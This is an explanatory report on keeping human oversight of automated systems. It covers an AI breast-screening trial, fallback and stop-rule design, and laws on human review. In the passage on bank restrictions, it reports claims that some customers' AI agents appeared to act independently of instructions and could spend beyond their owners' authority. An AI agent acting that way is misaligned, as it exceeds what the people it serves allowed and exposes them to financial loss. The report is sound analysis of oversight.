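MASAI, a randomised trial of AI in breast screening in southwest Sweden, is the strongest evidence so far that a hospital can reduce a human check and get better results. Two radiologists normally read each woman's mammogram (an X-ray image of the breasts). With AI support, one radiologist read most of the mammograms alone. Radiologists did 44% less reading and found more cancers, without raising more false alarms.

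### Double reading

Double reading, in which two radiologists read each woman's images, is standard in European screening because cancers are rare and easy to miss. Each radiologist decides whether to recall the woman for further tests or let her wait for her next routine screening. Two radiologists settle difficult cases together at a consensus meeting. In some programmes the second reader does not know the first reader's opinion. In Malmö, where staff read all the trial's images, the second reader could see it, so the two readings were not fully independent.

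The second reader finds few additional cancers. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite an estimate of 0.44 per 1,000 women, or about 2,300 extra readings for each extra cancer. Many countries are short of breast radiologists to do these readings. Even two readers miss some cancers, which doctors may later diagnose between screenings. These interval cancers generally have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening.

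### How the AI sorted the mammograms

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. The AI was Transpara 1.7, a deep-learning program from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical. It changed the procedure as follows:

1. Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. Examinations that scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist. Those that scored 10 went to two.
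3. The radiologists saw the score and read the images without any marks. For scores of 8 to 10, they then looked again with marks on the suspicious spots.
4. Transpara flagged the riskiest 1% separately. Radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.
5. If Transpara failed to produce a score, which happened in 0.8% of cases, the examination got standard double reading.

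Radiologists made every decision to recall. Lång and colleagues showed them the AI's score to "take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". They expected a low score to discourage needless recalls and a high score to make radiologists less likely to dismiss a cancer. Most designers try to suppress automation bias, and using it this way helps only when the scores are right.

The scores were right most of the time. Among the first 40,000 women in the AI group, 7% of examinations scored 10, and these accounted for 85% of the cancers found.

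| Risk score | Examinations | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

The table probably overstates the AI's performance somewhat. It counts only cancers that radiologists found, and a radiologist who saw a score of 3 may have been more likely to miss a cancer.

### What "non-inferior" means

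A new method can find more cancers without helping anyone, if the additional ones would never have caused harm. The researchers therefore built the trial around the rate of interval cancers. They aimed to show that AI-supported reading was non-inferior to double reading, which they defined in advance as leading to at most 20% more interval cancers. They accepted this margin because the AI would save so much work. To meet it, the whole 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two groups' interval cancer rates had to lie below 1.2.

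Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in The Lancet as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026). The detection rates in the table come from an earlier analysis of the same women, which Sánchez summarises.

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers found at screening per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
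| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer who got no false alarm) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, a ratio of 0.88. The confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, and the AI narrowly passed the test. The observed difference was only about 11 women out of some 53,000 in each group and was not statistically significant. In a comment quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2026), Gommers and colleagues acknowledge that the trial was too small to show superiority.

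The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant. Sensitivity is

cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + interval cancers),

which for the AI group is 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. Most of the improvement came from finding 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, since interval cancers fell by only 0.2. With double reading, the other 1.2 would presumably have come to light at a later screening or never. Earlier treatment may help some of these women, while others may have had treatment they did not need.

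At the interim analysis, 22 of the 41 extra cancers were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue. Some in situ cancers never become dangerous. The final results are more reassuring, because sensitivity was higher for invasive cancers but not for in situ ones. Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

The interim analysis was also a safety check. The researchers could have halted the trial if AI-supported reading had found only 3 cancers per 1,000 women, but it found 6.1. Radiologists had done 46,345 readings in the AI group, 44% fewer than the 83,231 in the other group. At 50 readings an hour, the difference is about 740 hours of one radiologist's time, though nobody timed the work.

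The second reader may still have been useful. The trial removed most second readings and added AI support at the same time, so it cannot separate the two effects. Going from two readers to one would miss about 18 more cancers in 40,000 women, based on the estimate of 0.44 per 1,000. Screening found 41 more cancers in the AI group than in the control group, so the AI may have more than made up for that loss. Giving AI support to two readers for every woman might have found even more, but it would have saved no work.

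### What the hospital kept

A radiologist still looked at every mammogram. If the AI had cleared mammograms with scores of 1 to 7 by itself, the hospital would have avoided another 30,464 readings, about two-thirds of those that remained. The hospital would also have missed six of the 244 cancers it found, or one for every 6,700 women screened.

Copenhagen's screening programme has used a similar arrangement since November 2021, with the AI and one radiologist reading low-risk examinations. *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening* (Vejborg, 2026) reports that radiologists found 14 cancers among 53,438 of these examinations. All 14 were new or had changed since the woman's previous mammogram, which the radiologists could see but the AI could not. Giving the AI older images may not solve this. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao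 and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian study in which doing so did not significantly change the AI's accuracy.

Radiologists also consider symptoms that women report. In the Swedish trial, 114 of the 440 recalls among women who scored 1 to 9 were for reported symptoms, such as a lump. Software that reads only the image does not receive this information, so a programme without a human reader would need another way to get it to a doctor.

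The riskiest cases also kept two readers, although other research suggests that a hospital might manage without the second. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which one radiologist and an AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did (95% confidence interval 0% to 9% more). *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a much larger British trial is now testing the same substitution on 700,000 women at 30 sites.

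Replacing the second reader with AI can shift some of the work to settling disagreements. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated this with Google's AI on about 116,000 past British mammograms. One reader and the AI together caught 231 cancers that two readers had missed, and missed 40 that two readers had caught. But radiologists would have had to do 60% more readings to settle disagreements.

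The Swedish hospital also had staff who could work without AI. Fourteen of its 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience in breast imaging, so they had learned the job before the trial introduced Transpara. Bainbridge's worry about the next generation applies here too, because these radiologists' successors would see far fewer normal mammograms if the AI cleared most of them.

### Mammograms that no radiologist reads

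The Spanish AITIC trial went further than the Swedish one by letting AI class low-risk examinations as normal without a radiologist. Two radiologists with AI support read the rest. In *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, Allegretto reports the results for 31,301 women, which were published in Nature Medicine in March 2026. Compared with standard double reading, workload fell by 63.6%, and detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. Recalls rose from 4.8% to 5.5%, or about seven additional recalls for each additional cancer detected.

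The trial measured what the AI strategy would have found, but every examination also had standard double reading, according to ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms*. Radiologists could therefore still recall a woman whom the AI had wrongly cleared.

The extra recalls may result partly from removing the easy cases. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* cites evidence that readers flag more images as abnormal when more of the images show cancer, and calls for tests of how radiologists perform on the cases the AI leaves them. In the Swedish AI group, radiologists found cancer in one examination in 164. Without the examinations the AI scored 1 to 7, it would have been about one in 39.

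In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara obtained the first CE mark for AI that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist (Constantin, 2026, *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*). The mark means that the system meets European safety requirements and that hospitals can buy it. At least one radiologist must still read any mammogram that is not clearly normal (Pixel Magazine, 2026, *IA alemã recebe primeira aprovação CE para dispensar radiologista*). The mark does not show what happens when a screening programme relies on the system for years.

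Letting AI read every mammogram alone looks much less promising. Vejborg describes a simulation on 114,421 past examinations from Copenhagen, in which researchers set the AI to find about as many cancers as the radiologists had. False alarms rose from 2,107 to 5,825. In another version, the AI alone read low-risk examinations and directly recalled women with the highest scores, while two radiologists read the rest. Compared with the radiologists' original results, false alarms fell by a quarter and sensitivity was 69.7% instead of 70.8%.

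### What the Swedish trial could not test

The trial used one version of one program, with one make of X-ray machine, at one reading centre. Hospitals update software and replace machines, and either change could introduce a common fault.

Suppose an update wrongly gave low scores to one in ten of the cancers that had previously scored 10. This would affect about one woman in 2,000. For each of these women, a single error would remove the second reader, the marks on the image and the high score that prompts a radiologist to take a finding seriously. The remaining radiologist might still see the cancer, but radiologists in other experiments did much worse when the AI had missed or misjudged one.

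Such a fault would be very hard to notice. A clinic that screens 1,000 women a week recalls about 22 of them, and that number typically varies by about five through chance alone. Even if the radiologist missed all the affected cancers, the clinic would make only one fewer recall every two weeks. Over a year that is about 26 fewer out of more than 1,100, which is within normal variation. The women would have no reason to complain, because they would have been told their results were normal, and their cancers might not be found for another two years.

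Lång and colleagues planned to store the trial's mammograms so that researchers could test updated software on images with known outcomes. These tests should catch many faults in an update, but not a problem with a particular hospital's equipment.

Kelly's team ran into an equipment problem of this kind. On past mammograms, Google's AI flagged 6.3% of women whose images came from an older scanner model and 10.9% of those from a newer one. The team then ran the AI in the background at 12 London sites, without affecting anyone's care. At the two services that ran those sites, it flagged 11.3% and 12.3% of women, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks, the researchers changed the AI's threshold. In real use, staff would notice an AI that recalls too many women because the clinics would soon fill up. They would be less likely to notice one that recalls too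 few, since it would slightly reduce their workload.

A complete failure of the AI would be less dangerous, because mammograms don't have to be read immediately. At the London sites, a radiologist typically first read a mammogram about two days after the screening. But if the AI stayed off for months, returning to double reading would mean about 80% more readings, and a hospital that had cut radiologist jobs to match the lower workload could not keep up.

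The trial also provides little evidence about the effects of relying on AI for years. It enrolled women for only 20 months, and before each session the radiologists rolled a die to decide whether to read for the AI group or the control group, so they read without AI in about half their sessions. Radiologists at a hospital that used AI for every woman would no longer get that practice. Lång and colleagues warned that proof of the AI's safety could lead radiologists to rely on it too much.

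## Designing a fallback: referral, stop rules and drills

A fallback keeps a service running when its automated system fails or staff can no longer trust it. An organisation designing one has to decide which cases people should review in normal times and when to halt the software. Simple formulas help with both decisions. Keeping people able to take over is harder, and most advice on how to do it doesn't include test results.

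### Which cases to send to a person

Referral, in which the system passes a case to a person instead of deciding it, makes sense when the errors it prevents would cost more than the reviews. Let *p* be the chance that the system is wrong about a case, *d* the chance that the reviewer corrects the error, *C* the cost of the error and *c* the cost of the review. The organisation pays *c* every time, but it saves *C* only if the system is wrong and the reviewer corrects it. It should therefore refer the case when

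*p* × *d* × *C* > *c*.

Suppose an error costs $2,000 and a review costs $20. If reviewers correct 80% of the errors referred to them, referral saves money when the chance of an error is above 20 ÷ (0.8 × 2,000), or 1.25%. If less careful reviewers correct only 40%, the threshold rises to 2.5%, so fewer cases are worth referring. Getting reviewers back to 80% would double the errors each review prevents, which is a reason to improve their work rather than shrink the team.

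The result depends heavily on whose losses count towards *C*. In the African microfinance trial, wrongly refusing a $600 loan cost the bank about $42 in profit. If a review costs $20 and reviewers correct 80% of errors, a lender that counts only its own $42 loss would send a refusal for review only if it was at least 60% likely to be wrong. If a wrong refusal also costs the applicant $300 and the lender counts that loss, the threshold drops to about 7%.

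Reviewers also turn some right decisions into wrong ones. If they do so with probability *h*, and both kinds of error cost the same, the condition becomes

*p* × *d* × *C* − (1 − *p*) × *h* × *C* > *c*.

In the first example, a reviewer who spoils just one right decision in a hundred raises the threshold from 1.25% to about 2.5%.

Limited review capacity raises the threshold further. If more cases pass it than staff can examine, they should start with those where a review saves the most. A 1% chance of a $50,000 error comes before a 10% chance of a $2,000 one. Suppose a team can review 600 cases a day, and reviewing the 600th would save $80 on average. Reviewing the next few would save nearly as much, so another reviewer who cleared 30 a day at $20 each would save the organisation up to $1,800 a day after costs.

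### Models that learn when to defer

The simplest way to estimate *p* is to use the model's own confidence. If a model gives a payment a 97% chance of being fraudulent, and its probabilities are usually accurate, blocking the payment has a 3% chance of being a mistake. The African bank's orange band, which sent uncertain cases to loan officers, was a cruder version of this method.

Whether to refer a case also depends on how well the reviewer would do, which a confidence score doesn't measure. A case with a 10% chance of error isn't worth referring if reviewers correct only 5% of such errors, because the expected saving is only $10. A case with a 2% chance of error is worth referring if a phone call would settle it 90% of the time, because the expected saving is then $36. Researchers working on "learning to defer" train a system to estimate both its own chance of error and the person's, and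 to pass on the cases the person is more likely to get right.

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and Jesus, 2024) tests a way of referring fraud cases to human analysts. The method weights missed fraud and false alarms differently and limits how many cases each analyst receives. It reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% compared with simpler methods, but the nine analysts on each team were simulated, so the figure doesn't show how a real fraud team would perform. *FiFAR* (2023), a fraud dataset built for this kind of research, also uses simulated experts, because large collections of real reviewers' decisions are unavailable and expensive to create.

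Real reviewers may also change in response to the cases they receive. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) warns that referral can give people a long run of similar cases, which may alter their accuracy. For example, an analyst who sees mostly honest payments might start releasing them by habit. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) criticises earlier methods for assuming that a person's performance stays constant. Its own method lets performance vary with workload and did better than existing methods on a benchmark designed to include fatigue. Either effect makes *d* depend on the referral policy, so an organisation has to keep measuring *d* after the policy starts.

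### Confident and wrong

The referral rule fails when the system is wrong but its confidence is high. Suppose a mistyped threshold makes the software block thousands of legitimate payments, and it estimates a 0.1% chance of error for each. The expected saving from reviewing each payment appears to be only $1.60, so the system refers none of them, even though every block is a mistake.

A model trained to defer can have the same weakness, because it learns where errors occurred in past data, which doesn't include new faults. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) lists as one of its limitations the assumption that cases in use follow the same distribution as the training data. A common fault can suddenly break that assumption.

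One defence is to have people review a random sample of decisions, regardless of the system's confidence scores. If a fault affects 5% of a lender's automatic decisions and staff check 20 a day, they have a 95% chance of seeing at least one affected case within three days. At $20 each, the checks cost $400 a day. But if reviewers recognise only 40% of the errors they see, the chance of catching one in three days falls to 70%. Sampling is therefore a slow way to detect a fault in a service that makes thousands of decisions an hour.

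### A stop rule for blocked payments

A preset stop rule can work much faster because it uses the total number of errors. The hypothetical bank with a growing backlog of blocked payments normally makes 500 wrong blocks a day, or about 21 an hour, and the fault that quadruples the rate raises this to about 83.

If wrong blocks occur independently of each other, the number per hour follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its average. With an average of 21, the standard deviation is about 4.6, so a limit of 40 an hour is more than four standard deviations above the average, and chance alone would trigger it about once a year. During the fault, the count would pass 40 in roughly half an hour. Stopping the faulty software after an hour would leave about 60 extra wrong blocks, which the bank's twenty reviewers could clear within a day. The backlog from the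 five-day fault took them 70 days to clear.

Detecting a smaller fault requires counting over a longer period. If wrong blocks rose by a fifth, to 25 an hour, they would rarely reach the hourly limit of 40. A second limit of 570 a day would catch the fault on about nine days in ten and give a false alarm every two or three years.

Errors are often not independent. For example, one blocked payroll can affect every employee of a company at once. If wrong blocks always came in groups of five, the average would still be 21 an hour, but the count would reach 40 by chance once or twice a day. Staff who get that many false alarms will soon ignore them. A bank could count affected employers instead of payments, or base the limit on its own past hourly counts. It would also need different limits for 3 a.m. and payday.

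### Estimating errors nobody has reported

The bank can see the total number of blocks immediately, but it can count the wrong ones only after someone investigates them. Suppose it normally blocks 2,000 payments a day and a quarter of those blocks are wrong. The fault would raise the total from 83 to 146 an hour. A wave of fraud could cause the same rise, so the bank would have to check a sample. Of 30 recent blocks chosen at random, reviewers would expect to find seven or eight wrong in normal times and about 17 during the fault. Twenty reviewers who dropped everything else could check those 30 in about half an hour.

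The bank can also estimate the number of wrong blocks from complaints. If one wrongly blocked customer in ten phones within an hour, the bank would normally get about two such calls an hour and about eight during the fault. Multiplying the calls by ten gives a rough total, but it will be far too low if the fault hits at night or the phone line is down.

Errors in lending and screening can take much longer to appear. Borrowers whom a faulty model should have refused may not miss a payment for months, so a lender would have to set limits on measures it can see sooner, such as the approval rate. In the breast-screening example, though, a software fault that hid some cancers might reduce a clinic's recalls by only one every two weeks. That change is too small for any weekly limit to catch, so staff would have to test the software regularly on old images with known results.

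### What happens after the stop

A service still needs a way to operate after its software is stopped. If a bank switches off its fraud filter, criminals can empty accounts, but if it stops all payments, customers can't buy food. The table compares ways to limit the damage, most of them taken from earlier cases.

| Design | Example | Cost or weakness | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe default | Swedish mammograms without an AI score went to two radiologists | More work for staff | Worked when 0.8% of scores failed; nobody tested a complete failure |
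| Reversible action | Thai banks' temporary holds expired after seven days | A thief may recover the money; a vendor still loses a week | Capped the length of wrongful holds, but didn't prevent the panic |
| Staged release | Researchers ran a screening AI in the background at 12 London sites | Delays benefits and urgent repairs | Revealed a badly set threshold before it affected anyone |
| Transaction limit | Thailand's default of 50,000 baht a day | Slows honest large payments and misses many small errors | No separate estimate of the fraud it prevented |
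| Separate backup system | Some Amazon customers kept data in another region | Paying for and maintaining two systems | Helped some customers in 2025; others found that both depended on Virginia |

A bank's safe default for a payment depends on whether wrongly releasing it or wrongly holding it would be worse. The bank might release a $40 supermarket purchase and hold a $40,000 transfer to a new account. A hospital might treat an unrated patient as urgent, but doing that for everyone would fill its urgent area.

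Staged release reduces the number of people a fault can reach. If the hypothetical bank tried a new fraud model on 1% of payments, the fault would wrongly block about 20 payments in a day instead of 2,000. Staff would normally see five wrong blocks in that group, so they would still have good evidence of a problem by the evening. Staging also delays the update for everyone else, which is harder to accept when it closes a security hole that attackers are already using. If CrowdStrike had first sent its faulty update to 1% of the 8.5 million computers that crashed, about 85,000 would have crashed, and the rest would have waited a little longer for protection.

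A separate backup system helps most when it fails for different reasons from the main one. Suppose the main system is down 1% of the time and the backup 5%. If the failures are unrelated, both are down at once 0.05% of the time. If one in ten of the main system's failures also disables the backup, that share almost triples. A simple set of fixed rules may therefore be a better backup for an AI fraud model than a second AI trained on the same data.

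### Limited permissions for customers' AI agents

An organisation can also limit what an automated system can do, so that some errors become impossible. Large American banks did this in October 2026 with their customers' AI agents. Some customers had given agents their bank passwords, and the banks feared the agents would spend or move money.

JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told investors that letting in outside AI agents was too risky for customers and the bank, according to Hong's *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (2026). The bank blocks agents that it detects using customers' passwords but supports data sharing that customers authorise through approved providers. Citigroup, Bank of America and the brokerage Charles Schwab announced similar restrictions within the same week. Authorised connections can still read balances, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside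 AI Agents Move Money* (2026).

A misled or faulty agent with read-only access cannot empty an account, but it can still expose private information or give bad advice that a customer may act on. The German bank Scalable Capital gives AI assistants somewhat more power. Hong explains that they can place trades if the user approves each one, but they cannot make payments or withdraw money. A person who has approved fifty sensible trades may not read the next one carefully. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) call this "approval fatigue" in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*.

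It is unclear how much harm the banks prevented. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cites unnamed people who said some agents had appeared to act independently of customers' instructions, and that many banks could not tell whether a customer had directed an agent's activity. But a Morgan Stanley spokesperson told Mills the bank had not seen rogue agents on its platforms. Schwab's chief executive, Richard Wurster, receives a daily count of blocked agents and said it was "not many", according to Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026). None of these sources gives a figure for money lost.

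The restrictions can also lock out legitimate customers if a bank mistakes them for agents, and one executive admitted to Mills that telling agents apart was a struggle. The banks also have their own products to promote. PYMNTS mentions a cash-management tool at JPMorgan and a product called Charley at Schwab. Yang's *How Smaller Banks Are Giving Agents Access to Accounts* describes banks that have chosen to allow agents in. A comparison of errors and fraud at the two groups of banks would be much better evidence than the large banks' fears, but nobody appears to have published one.

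JPMorgan went further in November and began blocking agents from shopping with card details that customers had given them, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026). A spending limit would be less restrictive but offer weaker protection. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) notes that an agent can stay within a card's limit and still exceed its authority. An agent with a $500 limit could spend $480 on office chairs when its owner had asked for printer paper. Some financial technology firms now offer cards that restrict an agent to a single transaction or a recurring budget.

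### Keeping reviewers alert

Bank staff know that reviewers may stop paying attention. The software and information company Wolters Kluwer asked 230 American bank professionals which human factor posed the greatest risk to their AI safety framework. Automation bias came first with 34%, followed by misaligned incentives (27%), a lack of skills (21%) and employees' use of unapproved AI (17%), according to American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*. The survey measures opinion, so it doesn't show how often reviewers at these banks miss errors.

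The most direct remedy is to have reviewers record their own decision before they see the AI's. Mitchell and colleagues say people are more likely to agree with an AI when its answer comes first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos concluded in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) that "cognitive forcing functions", design features that make people think before accepting AI advice, can reduce overreliance. But deciding first doesn't always prevent it. The physicians who accepted wrong AI advice because it cited a plausible source had already answered the same questions alone.

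Deciding first also takes longer than checking a finished answer. Suppose it raises the cost of a review from $20 to $30 and the share of errors corrected from 40% to 80%. The referral threshold falls from 2.5% to about 1.9%, so the organisation should review more cases even though each review costs more. If the share corrected rose only to 50%, the threshold would rise to 3%, and the extra time would be worthwhile only for the riskiest cases.

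Planted errors show whether measures like this are working. Leigh Coney, a consultant quoted by American Banker, recommends occasionally putting mistakes into AI output, recording how many reviewers catch, and sharing the results anonymously with the team. If a bank plants 50 errors in a month and reviewers catch 40, it can estimate *d* at 80%, give or take 11 percentage points. The reviews cost about $1,000. The errors must resemble real ones, and the software must remove any that reviewers miss before they affect a customer. A hospital could use past cases instead of live patients. American Banker gives no results from firms that have tried this, but planted errors did reveal doctors' weaknesses in the Lahore trials.

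Coney also suggests rotating reviews among teams and appointing a different "AI skeptic" each week to look for missed errors. Rotation may relieve boredom, but a newcomer is less likely to know what a normal case looks like. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotation, training to recognise fatigue, and deliberate pauses in an agent's work. Their position paper draws on earlier research, so it doesn't test how well these measures work together. The Chinese lender's weaker decisions at peak hours are modest evidence for limiting how many cases a reviewer takes in a row.

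Thorough checking can cost more than the automation saves. Patrick Hall of George Washington University describes an agent that prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person who then spends 11 hours verifying them. If 16 minutes of review costs $20, 11 hours costs $825. If an error costs $2,000 and reviewers correct 80% of mistakes, the check saves money only when the documents are more than 50% likely to be wrong. At that error rate, the lender should write the documents by hand. Hall expects firms to be tempted to remove the reviewers, since paying for both people and agents costs more.

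### Practising without the AI

Alert reviewers can still lose the ability to do the whole job. An organisation can preserve this ability by having staff do some ordinary work without AI. The Swedish radiologists read without AI in about half their sessions because of the trial's design. If a hospital read a tenth of its mammograms without AI, the technology would cut the number of readings by about 40% instead of 44%. That seems a small loss, but no study has established how much practice is enough, and the Polish endoscopists' detection rate fell even though they still practised regularly.

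Practice on single cases also doesn't show whether an organisation could manage an outage. In the American Banker article *What happens to your bank when AI systems go offline unexpectedly?*, Galletti and Goldman of MIT doubt that banks' manual procedures would work at full volume with current staff and skills. Many banks have cut back their older procedures as AI took over sorting and scoring. Galletti and Goldman recommend realistic exercises and a map of how long each AI system can be offline before customers suffer. They argue from experience and regulation and cite no trial of such drills. Hospitals' downtime reports, which describe missing and ignored procedures, offer some indirect support.

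One demanding proposal is to test whether an institution's current staff could run it for 72 hours under stress without AI. A specific person would have authority to switch the AI off, and observers would record how long the staff took to regain safe control. After the test, the AI would at first only advise, while people kept making the decisions.

The right duration depends on the service. In the microfinance pilots, a loan officer who relied on automatic renewals would fall only two or three loans behind after three working days by hand. A hospital that followed the American advice to keep enough paper forms for at least eight hours might have only a ninth of what it needed for 72 hours.

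No bank could process a million payments a day by hand, so a 72-hour test of payments would have to use simpler software and a reduced service. Staff could approve large or urgent payments while fixed rules handled the rest. The drill would take staff time and might delay real customers, and no published trial shows how much such drills reduce harm in a later outage.

### Testing "When Not to Automate"

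An organisation can also decide not to automate a job because a failure would be too hard to recover from. *When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026), from the AI lab of the Spanish bank Santander, proposes a formal procedure for this decision. Automating the job must first be expected to bring a net benefit of at least 15%. The job is then scored from 0 to 1 on four risks: losing expertise, becoming less resilient, breaching regulations and damaging trust. If any score is 0.70 or more, a person stays involved in some way.

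Their loan-approval example has no manual fallback, can tolerate 24 hours of downtime and has three other systems depending on it. Its resilience score is a weighted average:

| Part of the resilience score | Score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to recover | 0.643 | 0.35 | 0.225 |
| Detecting new threats and passing cases to people | 0.579 | 0.35 | 0.203 |
| Number of dependent systems | 0.600 | 0.30 | 0.180 |
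| Total | | | 0.608 |

The job therefore passes the resilience test even though nobody could take over from the software. A manual backup would lower the score by only 0.10. Without one, the job would fail only if the lender could tolerate about six hours of downtime or less.

The authors agreed on the weights and the threshold within the lab in early 2026, and they say the settings are not official Santander policy. The weights do not affect the result in this example, because each part scores below 0.65 and no set of weights could produce an average of 0.70. With a threshold of 0.60, however, the job would fail.

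In the British version of the example, regulation keeps a person involved. The regulatory score of 0.85 leads to a "hybrid" arrangement in which AI does the work and a person supervises. If the law did not require human review, the score would fall to about 0.68 and the job would pass the regulatory check. A final check on the combined risks could still flag the job, but only if its scores for expertise and trust averaged more than about 0.54.

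The procedure also gives a warning when at least 80% of a process, measured by working time, is automated. A legally required human reviewer anywhere in the process cancels the warning, even if the review is as ineffective as Robodebt's.

The paper's default forecast is that resilience risk falls by 0.02 a year as AI becomes more reliable. That would reduce the loan example's score to about 0.51 in five years, even if nobody creates a manual fallback. The paper acknowledges that different analysts might rate the same job differently. The procedure's results are being compared with past automation decisions, but no findings have been reported yet. Until they are, a bank could use the list of risks as a starting point, but it should treat the lack of a working fallback as a reason to stop, whatever the average score.

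## Laws that require a person to be able to step in

In the Santander lab's British example, regulation kept a person involved in loan decisions. Three kinds of legal rule can do this. A right to human review helps someone who disputes a decision. A duty to oversee an AI system requires companies to build and run it so that people can supervise it. A duty of continuity requires companies to keep a service going when technology fails. None of the main European rules expressly requires a bank to keep staff who could do the software's job.

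### The right to human review

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It covers decisions made by simple rules as well as by AI. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

A company may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes this necessary, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it. Where the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automation must provide its own safeguards, which may be different.

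The word "solely" leaves a loophole, because a lender could pay someone to click "confirm" on every refusal. European data protection authorities have tried to close it with guidelines under which the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in a case about Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. Uber said employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their role was little more than symbolic.

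The EU's Court of Justice dealt with another loophole in December 2023, in Case C-634/21. A bank had refused a German woman a loan after SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that the bank had made the decision, but the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, so neither company could fully explain the refusal. The court ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, lenders almost always refused applicants with low scores.

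Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025), in *Crediting Humans*, read the ruling as covering any process in which a person merely accepts a system's recommendation. This extension is reasonable, but the judges were ruling on an outside agency's score and set no numerical threshold for "strongly". Officers at the African microfinance bank plainly did not draw strongly on the score, since they overruled most of its rejections. A lender whose staff confirm 98% of refusals would find that harder to show, although a high rate of agreement can also mean that the system is usually right.

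In February 2025 the court added a right to a usable explanation. In Case C-203/22, a mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to know which of her data the company that ran the check had used, and how. The company could meet this duty by telling her how different data would have changed the result, but a complex formula alone would not be enough.

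EU countries also had to apply a new consumer credit directive from 20 November 2026. It covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000 and gives applicants a right to human review whenever the credit assessment involves automated processing, even if an employee also took part. Britain, by contrast, has loosened its data protection law. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows fully automated decisions in more cases, but keeps the right to contest them. The Act defines these as decisions without "meaningful human involvement".

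A right to review helps only the people who use it. If a model wrongly refuses 1,000 loan applicants, 10% of them ask for a review, and reviewers correct 60% of those cases, then 60 people get their loans and the other 940 remain wrongly refused.

### When Aadhaar fails to recognise someone

Aadhaar, India's national identity system, links a 12-digit number to a person's fingerprints and iris scans. Many people need it to collect subsidised food, but a scanner may reject the worn fingerprints of a labourer or an elderly person. The software only matches biometric data and does not assess who deserves help. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* includes these exclusions among its case studies of real-world failures.

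In 2018 India's Supreme Court upheld the use of Aadhaar for welfare benefits by four to one. The majority accepted that authentication sometimes fails, but relied on the government's assurance that nobody entitled to a benefit would lose it for that reason. People the system did not recognise were to prove their identity by other means. The government put the system's accuracy at 99.76%. A failure rate of 0.24% among 1.2 billion people would affect about 2.9 million. Justice D.Y. Chandrachud, dissenting, wrote that constitutional guarantees "cannot be subject to the vicissitudes of technology".

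The assurance works only if the person behind the counter knows about the exception and is willing to use it. The court was more specific in April 2025, in a case brought by Pragya Prasun, an acid attack survivor who could not complete a bank's digital identity check because it required her to blink. Among other measures, the judges ordered that a human officer with the power to override the automated rejection review applications that fail because of such barriers.

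### The duty to oversee an AI system

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to systems the act classes as high-risk. Most of its requirements fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name.

| Clause | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 14(1) | People must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use |
| 14(2) | Oversight must aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including from foreseeable misuse |
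| 14(3) | The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider builds them in or specifies them for the organisation using the system |
| 14(4)(a) | Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect anomalies |
| 14(4)(b) | They must be able to remain aware of automation bias |
| 14(4)(c) | They must be able to interpret the output correctly |
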